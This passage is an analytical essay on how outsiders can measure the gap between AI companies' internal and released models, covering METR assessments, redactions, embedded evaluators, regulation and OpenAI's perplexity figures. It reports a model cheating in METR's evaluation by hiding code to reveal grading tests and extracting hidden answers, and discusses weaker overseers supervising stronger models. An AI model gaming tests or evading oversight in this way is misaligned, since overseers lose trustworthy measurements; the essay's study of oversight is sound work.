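A user can also split the budget among many independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten short attempts raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models benefited less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts.

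In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is right. In practice, someone has to identify the correct attempt. A Lean checker can do this for formal proofs. For mathematics problems, Davidson and colleagues describe a separately trained model that picked the best of 100 solutions, for a gain of more than 26 at 200 times the running cost. Customers can run as many attempts as they can afford, but if a company has privately trained a good model for choosing among answers, its staff will get more out of the same number of attempts than customers will.

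### Fine-tuning and missing safeguards

A company can fine-tune its own models cheaply, but outsiders often can't fine-tune them at all. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Engels and colleagues could not fine-tune many of the commercial models in their oversight games. A company can also fine-tune its newest model on its own research code. Outsiders could not do this even with full access to the model, because they don't have the code.

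If a company gives a fine-tuned model a new name, the gain from fine-tuning counts towards the company's internal lead until the model is released. Otherwise, the gain counts as elicitation. The outsider's error is the same either way, because the error formula adds the two.

An outsider also needs the company's help to measure how much more a model can do without its safeguards. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. METR's public post gives no separate score for the railfree version, so readers can't tell how much difference the safeguards made. An ordinary customer can only attempt the comparison by trying to trick the model into complying.

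### Three time horizons for one model

Even an evaluator with good access to a model may be unable to settle on one number for its ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tries to get a model's best performance before measuring it. Staff first run the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to its ability. After the main run, they check whether the model had enough tokens. The result is a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

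With GPT-5.6 Sol, this went wrong because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
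|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and says its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The interval in the middle row is very wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

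A model that gets bad work accepted by exploiting the grader has failed the task, but it has also shown an ability that an overseer needs to know about. The usual method, which gives the 11.3-hour figure, counts the exploit only as a failure. The 270-hour figure counts it as a success, the same as honest programming. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a company that words them differently may see a different rate.

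### A gain with no new model to announce

Outsiders have some chance of noticing a new model because it has a name and usually a release date. An elicitation gain is harder to notice. It can come months after an assessment, when someone improves the harness or fine-tunes the model for a particular job. It can also come without any new technique, since, as AISI points out, larger token budgets become affordable as the price per token falls. A company that relied on an earlier measurement of its oversight gap would then be using an outdated figure, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

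Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one believed to be dangerous. Choosing the buffer's size is difficult, because one based on METR's comparison of programming harnesses would be close to zero, while one based on the ARC-AGI-3 result would be very large.

Whether a gain makes oversight harder depends on who gets it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran GPT-5.4 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, in a basic harness and in Codex. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, and nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. If nano were overseeing GPT-5.4, the gap between them in programming would be one of four numbers:

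| | Nano in the basic harness | Nano in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in the basic harness | 13.1 points | −1.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 17.3 points | 2.6 points |

With the same two models, the gap can be 17.3 points or slightly negative. Giving both of them the better harness nearly closes it. (These are scores for writing code, and skill at reviewing it may not improve by the same amount.)

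More computation, by contrast, seems to widen the gap between older and newer models. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend in cybersecurity skill was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If a company gives an old, trusted overseer and a new model the same increase in computation, the overseer probably falls further behind.

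Extra computation also helps most when a model can find out whether it is right. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, success rose by 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points if they did not. A coding agent can keep running tests until its program passes. Its overseer has to look for faults those tests miss, as in the Django patch, and often cannot tell whether it has found them all.

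An undisclosed gain is more likely to strengthen the overseen model than the overseer. Companies earn money from the work and pay extra to have it checked, so they have more reason to upgrade the model that does the work. The main exception is a company that uses the same model in both roles and upgrades the harness for both.

### Do the techniques become public?

Secrecy about elicitation matters less when the techniques spread quickly, as many do. OpenAI explained its ARC-AGI-3 settings in detail. Outsiders sometimes find a technique first. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two people outside the organisation, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematics problem. Epoch AI then reproduced the result in its own harness, where models from Anthropic and Google also solved the problem at least some of the time. Epoch AI says in *About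 FrontierMath* (2026) that it hopes to copy techniques from other prominent AI discoveries and plans to release any useful code.

However, these examples are a biased sample, because techniques that stay secret leave no public record. The survey by Davidson and colleagues has the same limitation, since it drew on published papers. Companies also have more reason to publish some techniques than others. OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining why its model had scored poorly in a public comparison, but it has much less interest in explaining how to get better AI research out of a model, because its competitors would benefit.

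Publishing a technique doesn't always give outsiders the means to use it. Publication helps most with prompts and harnesses, which are easy to copy. It helps less when a technique needs a large computation budget, and hardly at all when it needs fine-tuning or a model without safeguards, unless the company grants access.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra had solved five. Anyone can check a Lean proof, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts it took or what they cost. A bigger budget may therefore explain part of the difference, along with OpenAI's use of an unreleased model.

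## Who can see the internal models, and can they check the gap for everyone else?

Outsiders can check a Lean proof themselves, but not a company's claim that one unreleased model is 100 points ahead of another. For that, they need someone they trust to get access to the models, or to records about them, and report back. In 2026 this was usually METR. Readers of its reports have to trust the information the company supplied and METR's analysis of it. They also have to trust that nothing the company removed before publication would have changed the conclusion.

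### The spring assessment of four companies

METR organised its February and March 2026 pilot assessment around companies instead of individual models, so that it could repeat the assessment periodically whether or not they had released a new model. This approach suits the problem of internal leads because assessments tied to product launches would miss a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to launch.

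The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR ran its own evaluations on the internal models and on public ones. METR used this access to assess a different risk, but it is also the right kind of access for measuring an internal lead, because the same evaluator can give an internal and a public model the same test and subtract one score from the other.

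METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could be disclosed. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval, so this process gave it more editorial control.

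A company could also leave without the public hearing about it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so the participants may not be typical. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and the two with the widest oversight gaps leave after reading their private reports. Even if every figure about the remaining four were correct, their average gap would understate the industry's. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but readers would not know if it had.

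METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also says that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no important information was missing. That statement may not hold for the oversight gap, because METR meant important for judging whether AI agents could operate inside a company without permission. An internal model's exact score might matter little for that judgment but a great deal for calculating the chance that a weaker model can supervise it.

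METR is unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

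That admission worries me less than the silent exits do, because dropping a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary editing. METR is reluctant to invite comparisons between companies, but it could publish how far a company's internal models are ahead of its released ones without ranking Anthropic against OpenAI.

### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more information about a single company. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, model answers and the amounts agents had spent on those tasks. It also received data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code production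 and spending on AI agents, plus internal surveys and documents about research AI systems had done by themselves.

METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a broad range of topics agreed in advance, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

However, METR did not run the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither requested nor received access to them for this study. METR could check the scores for inconsistencies with the other records, but it could not rerun a test to find out whether a score was wrong. In the spring, it had been able to run internal models but had far less information about any one company. Checking an oversight gap would require both model access and detailed company information, because the evaluator has to measure two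 models and find out which one Anthropic uses to supervise the other, and with what tools.

METR also depended on Anthropic for part of the analysis. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR says it worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know the most at the company about measuring how AI speeds up research. The researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. An outsider would struggle to interpret the data without such help, but it comes from employees of the company being assessed.

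METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and the published account shows no sign that Anthropic tried to change them.

Some published details are useful even without the underlying data. Brinsa singles out the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees, because it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Outsiders can use that date to work out how long staff had a model before the public did. But The Indian Express reports that METR understands "Model 2" and the other code names it received to be different from the ones used inside Anthropic. If an employee tells a journalist about an internal model by its usual name, readers may be unable to match it to anything METR measured.

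### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

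METR warns that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR's staff did not all agree on the headline estimate, and their understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as they received more detailed information. A different evaluator who saw the same 100 pages might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

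Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the arguments for and against them.

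His second reason is a good one for hiding a research method. If a new way of generating training data doubles the pace of progress, publishing it could speed up every competitor. It is a much weaker reason for hiding how well a model performs, since competitors can't learn how to build a model from its score. Anthropic's redactions seem to roughly follow this distinction, because METR was able to publish a trend on the capabilities index that includes the unreleased models, from which outsiders learned more about how fast Anthropic's models were improving than about why.

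The critics mostly accept that access required some secrecy. Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but prefers this report to none. He suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Brinsa is more concerned that outsiders get little evidence and get it late, when a model may already be helping to build its successor.

A subpoena would address McCandlish's objection if Congress kept the document confidential. The public would still be relying on someone else's judgement, but Congress would not need the company's permission to read the document, and it could disagree with METR's reading of it.

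McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis can help outsiders check METR's conclusions only as far as it releases data that METR had to leave out, because a matching figure drawn from the same hidden data would not give them a second measurement.

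### A difference between two versions

METR's reading of Anthropic's August risk report is the best example so far of a trusted reader finding something outsiders could not. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

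The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would guess from it that the estimate was so close to two. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

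METR had disagreed with Anthropic in public before. It reviewed the company's February risk report with access to non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In 2025, however, METR had found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk justified on balance. This mixed record makes METR more credible than if it always agreed or always objected, but it cannot show what METR would do if an objection might put its access at risk.

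The correction was also slow. METR's review came out 83 days after the August report, and Models 3 and 4 had both finished training in the meantime. Theorists can still use a correction this late to judge how far to discount the company's public statements, but overseers learn little from it about the system they are dealing with by then.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedding evaluators permanently could shorten that delay. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea of independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Both companies pledged to allow it. The November study of Anthropic's pace was a separate project begun earlier.

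*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that during negotiations both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant evidence about a model's risks. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

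Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

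Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, provided that it doesn't reveal what they cover. These terms are much better for readers than those of the autumn study:

| | Spring pilot | Autumn study of Anthropic | Embedded team at Anthropic |
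|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, including raw chains of thought | Scores and records, but no use of the models | Systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams |
| What the company can remove | Any of its non-public information | Any non-public information | Only information in narrow, predefined categories |
| What METR can disclose about redactions | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Also whether it considers them justified |

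The embedded team could come closest to checking an oversight gap. If it has access to the best internal model and the tools that staff use with it, the team could measure both the internal lead and the elicitation gain. It should be able to do this even if the architecture stays secret, because it can compare two models on a test without knowing how either is built. But the assessment Anthropic announced is of risks, incidents and practices, and nobody has yet said that the team will publish a capability gap.

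Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more information and can publish without approval. In October, Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

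OpenAI had not yet carried out its part of the pledge in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI also signed the voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, but signing it commits a company to much less than giving six outsiders laptops does.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established practice. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will miss whatever they don't reach.

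Krell is probably right about auditing a whole company, but checking one capability gap is a much smaller job. Fewer than three full-time people carried out the autumn study of Anthropic's progress. A bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include economic and operational independence, but Anthropic also decides who meets them.

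Even when a company chooses its evaluator, the evaluator can hide the test questions from it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hidden questions would make a reported gap more credible, because the company could not train its reviewing model on them to make the gap look narrower. AVERI, led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI supported the bill that became Illinois's SB 315, and MINT Research says such access is becoming a legal obligation.

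### What companies must report by law

Legal duties matter because a company cannot withdraw from them when the findings are embarrassing. Kwon and Casper examined how American and European rules from 2025 treat internal deployment, and found three gaps. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal systems. Companies may have to assess a system at a single point in time even though it keeps changing. Regulators also know much less than the companies do. The main laws differ in which of these gaps they leave open.

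California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use most directly. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and specifically the risk that a model will get around oversight mechanisms. The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively internally.

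The company must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 partly closes the second gap that Kwon and Casper found, because reports keep coming while a model remains internal. The third gap stays open, because the state receives the company's summary of its own assessment and has no access to the model.

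The public receives a separate transparency report when a company deploys a new model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays internal never triggers a report. Neither the transparency report nor the summary of catastrophic risk has to state how capable the internal model is compared with the best released one. A company could write a complete and truthful summary without including any figure the state could use to work out its internal lead.

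Two other provisions could help indirectly. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If it defends its safety by claiming that its overseer is nearly as capable as the model it oversees, and knows this is false, it may be breaking the law. It must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days, including those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state would learn from such a report that oversight had failed, but not how wide the capability gap was.

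New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made after the governor signed it brought it close to California's law. Large developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, they will apparently have to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires. The Act does not add a requirement to compare internal models with released ones.

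The EU AI Act is the least clear about whether it covers a purely internal model. Its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the European market. The introductory recitals exclude models used only for research and development before they reach the market. They also exclude models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but state that models with systemic risk (roughly, those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm) should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

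These passages could support opposite conclusions about a model like Model 2. A company could say the model is a research tool that was never on the market. A regulator could reply that it poses systemic risk, or that it helps write code for products sold in Europe. Pistillo's memorandum on internal deployment in the AI Act sets out several ways of reading the Act to cover such models, and objections based on the Act's research exceptions.

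Where the Act applies, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model does at 10^25 operations of training computation. The company must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials would learn from the notification that a powerful model exists, but training computation is a poor guide to how far that model is ahead of a released one.

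The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, comes closest to requiring a comparison. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time it places the model on the market. It updates the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Each report must describe the model's capabilities at a high level and how they differ from those of the company's other models on the market. It must also explain how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

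An official who reads that report could learn which model oversees which, something outsiders rarely know. But the comparison is in words, with no required scale, and it is due around the time the model's internal lead over released models disappears.

| | What the company reports about internal use | To whom | How often | Comparison with released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
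| RAISE Act (New York) | Apparently the same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently the same, from 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | No regular report specific to internal use | Commission and AI Office, for notifications and incidents | When a model meets the threshold or an incident occurs | No |
| EU code of practice | Model report, including use on other models | AI Office | By market release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | In words, with the company's other models on the market |

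The regulators in this table could see information that the public cannot, but none of these duties requires a figure for the internal lead or the oversight gap. A regulator without such a figure cannot confirm claims about the gap for outsiders.

### Using a number that only the evaluator can recompute

Suppose an embedded evaluator published a finding that a company's best model is 200 Elo points, give or take 50, above the model that reviews its work. A theorist could put this gap into the formula that Engels and colleagues use. If general ability translates one-for-one into skill at the task and the reviewer has no built-in advantage, the reviewer's chance of winning is 24%, with a range of 19% to 30% given the uncertainty in the gap. The theorist could reasonably prefer this to a calculation with an invented gap.

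She would still be assuming the slopes. If each extra point of general ability gave the overseen model two points of skill at evading the reviewer, a gap of 200 points would reduce the reviewer's chance to 9%, well outside the range she had calculated. To measure the slope, she would need results on that task for several models, including the unreleased ones, and a trusted figure for the general gap doesn't provide them.

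METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends heavily on choices in the analysis. The main figure was 1.9, but Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Publishing the alternatives lets sceptical readers choose a different figure, but they need the underlying scores to test an assumption that METR did not try.

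Converting the gap to a different scale is harder still. A theorist may care about a narrower skill than Anthropic's index measures, such as finding planted faults in code. She cannot calculate the gap in that skill from the gap on the index, so someone has to test both models on it.

She could send METR the test and the scoring rules, and METR could run them on the unreleased model and return only the two scores. This would give her a measurement on the scale she needs without the company having to expose the model. The spring pilot shows that companies will sometimes let METR run their internal models, though a team of six could not handle many requests.

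A second evaluator with the same access would also help, since it could repeat METR's measurement and catch its mistakes. As long as METR is the only evaluator at Anthropic's top tier, outsiders cannot tell its errors from its good judgements. If the theorist uses METR's value to predict that oversight will work, and oversight then fails, she cannot tell whether her theory or METR's value was wrong.

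## Could companies publish the size of the gap?

A company could publish the size of the gap itself, rather than ask an evaluator to vouch for it, if it can show how far ahead its internal models are without revealing how it built them. OpenAI tried something close to this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that put OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released, on a single scale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

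### One score for every model since GPT-3.5

The scale, log-perplexity, applies to base models. A base model has completed only pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The company then trains it further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a test text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

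Suppose a program contains the line "return total / count". After seeing "return", a model gives "total" a probability of 0.5, then gives the division sign 0.1 and "count" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the model's score is their average, 1.07. A better model that gives the same three tokens 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.74. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

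The formula e^(−L) converts a score L into the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct token. The table shows this probability alongside the values from Pachocki's post.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
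| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further capabilities, not yet known |

On this scale, only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves previously open math problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.70.

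The last two points on OpenAI's plot are GPT-6.2 Astra, apparently its newest released model, and an unnamed internal model that scores better. The gap between them is OpenAI's internal lead, measured in log-perplexity. The text of the post doesn't include a figure for either model, but it can be used to estimate an upper bound on the lead. Pachocki describes the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as still to come, so the internal model presumably scores above 0.70. The base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6.2 Astra and presumably worse, scores about 0.82. The lead is therefore probably less than 0.12. This bound is loose, since the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08.

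The plot dates models by their release or evaluation, so it may make recent progress look somewhat too fast, for the same reason as METR's trend line for Anthropic.

### What the score misses

The biggest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. By one reading of the plot, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although GPT-5.2 is nearly three years newer and far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its log-perplexity.

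Two models can also have the same score and very different abilities, so there is no simple way to convert between scores and abilities. If a company trained its released model for another six months on research tasks and kept the result internal, the published lead could be close to zero while the real lead was large. The score would also leave out any gain from elicitation.

It can also make a model look more useful than it is. Shortly after OpenAI's post, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that a Microsoft base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) seems to describe the same Microsoft model, which had finished 38 days of pretraining on 16,000 Nvidia chips but was still in further training in October. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished that stage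 months earlier. The similar scores mean that Microsoft is starting from a similar base model, but they are a poor guide to how good the finished model will be.

Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. These circumstances are unusual. Most developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split the text, and the choice affects the score. For example, one tokenizer might cut a 1,200-byte file into 400 tokens. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token would then have a total error of 320. Another tokenizer might cut the same file into 300 longer tokens. A model that predicts the whole file equally well would still have a total error of 320, but its log-perplexity would be 1.07 per token.

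Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example then score 0.38. Dividing the total error by the length of the file makes the scores comparable, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by ln 2 only converts natural logarithms into bits.

The tokenizer may also have distorted OpenAI's own plot. GPT-4o and later models use a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a larger vocabulary. It tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, later models look worse than they should next to GPT-4, and pretraining may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the plot shows. The gap between the newest released model and the internal one wouldn't be affected if both use the same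 tokenizer.

A company that reports bits per byte still has the problem of choosing the text. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most. Private code also has the advantage that rival models cannot have memorised it, but outsiders can't recompute the score without the code. A model trained on the rest of OpenAI's code may also score better on the snapshot than an equally good model from another company. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, which is one reason for caution about the exact shape of the curve.

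A shared test set would need to be secret from every developer whose models it tests, or too new for any of them to have trained on. An independent evaluator could hold one. Until then, a company can publish the gap between its own models, which is the comparison that matters for measuring its internal lead. OpenAI's internal and released models were scored on the same test, so many of the distortions that spoil comparisons between companies should largely cancel out.

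Even that distance is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some of what programmers write, such as variable names, is arbitrary, so no model could predict all of it. Suppose the internal model scores 0.70 and the released one 0.76. The internal model has eliminated 13% of the released model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a lead that looks constant on the plot may be growing.

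Log-perplexity also doesn't give oversight researchers the ratings that the equations of Engels and colleagues require for the overseer and the overseen model. If OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer still share a base model, the difference between their scores is zero, whether the reviewer catches every serious bug or none. A human reviewer has no useful score on this scale, because people can be good at finding faults in a program and bad at guessing its next token. Google DeepMind researchers have also warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

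So OpenAI has published one component of its internal lead, and only for the first stage of training. It is still useful, because log-perplexity has allowed OpenAI to compare models from GPT-3.5 onwards, whereas benchmarks lose their value when the best models approach full marks. A company can also calculate log-perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before any of its staff have used the model for work. And log-perplexity falls when a company learns to train a better base model with the same number of operations, an improvement that would not affect whether the model meets the computation thresholds in California's and the EU's laws.

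Pachocki wants to use the number for more than transparency. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to evade, because a company that reached it could stop pretraining and keep improving its models in other ways. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 do have nearly the same perplexity score, such a limit would have allowed almost three years of progress between them.

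### What a number gives away

Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. Whether other companies should agree depends on what a competitor could do with the information.

A competitor can't copy a training method from a score. OpenAI's plot shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, with a smaller contribution from AI systems. That is of some interest to the public, but a rival that wants to catch up needs to know what the research found. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would reveal more, because it would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. It still wouldn't describe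 the methods, but rivals could judge from it whether there were better methods worth looking for.

A score could also speed up rivals by alarming them. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about a different figure, the share of computation a company devotes to its internal models, since competitors that see it rise may feel forced to accelerate their own AI research. However, competitors won't necessarily assume that a silent company is making no progress. By late November, they could read in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. A rumour like that may alarm a rival more than a figure would, because it sets no upper limit on the lead.

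The risk of theft is a better reason to protect a model than to hide its score. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue that a country trying to reach the frontier would have to steal an internal model, because a released one is already months old. They describe several security failures, including a July 2025 incident in which a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Publishing the size of the gap might help a thief decide which company to target, but it wouldn't help the thief get in, and the companies with the best models are already well known. Details of where a company stores its models, who can use them and how it monitors them would be much more useful to an attacker.

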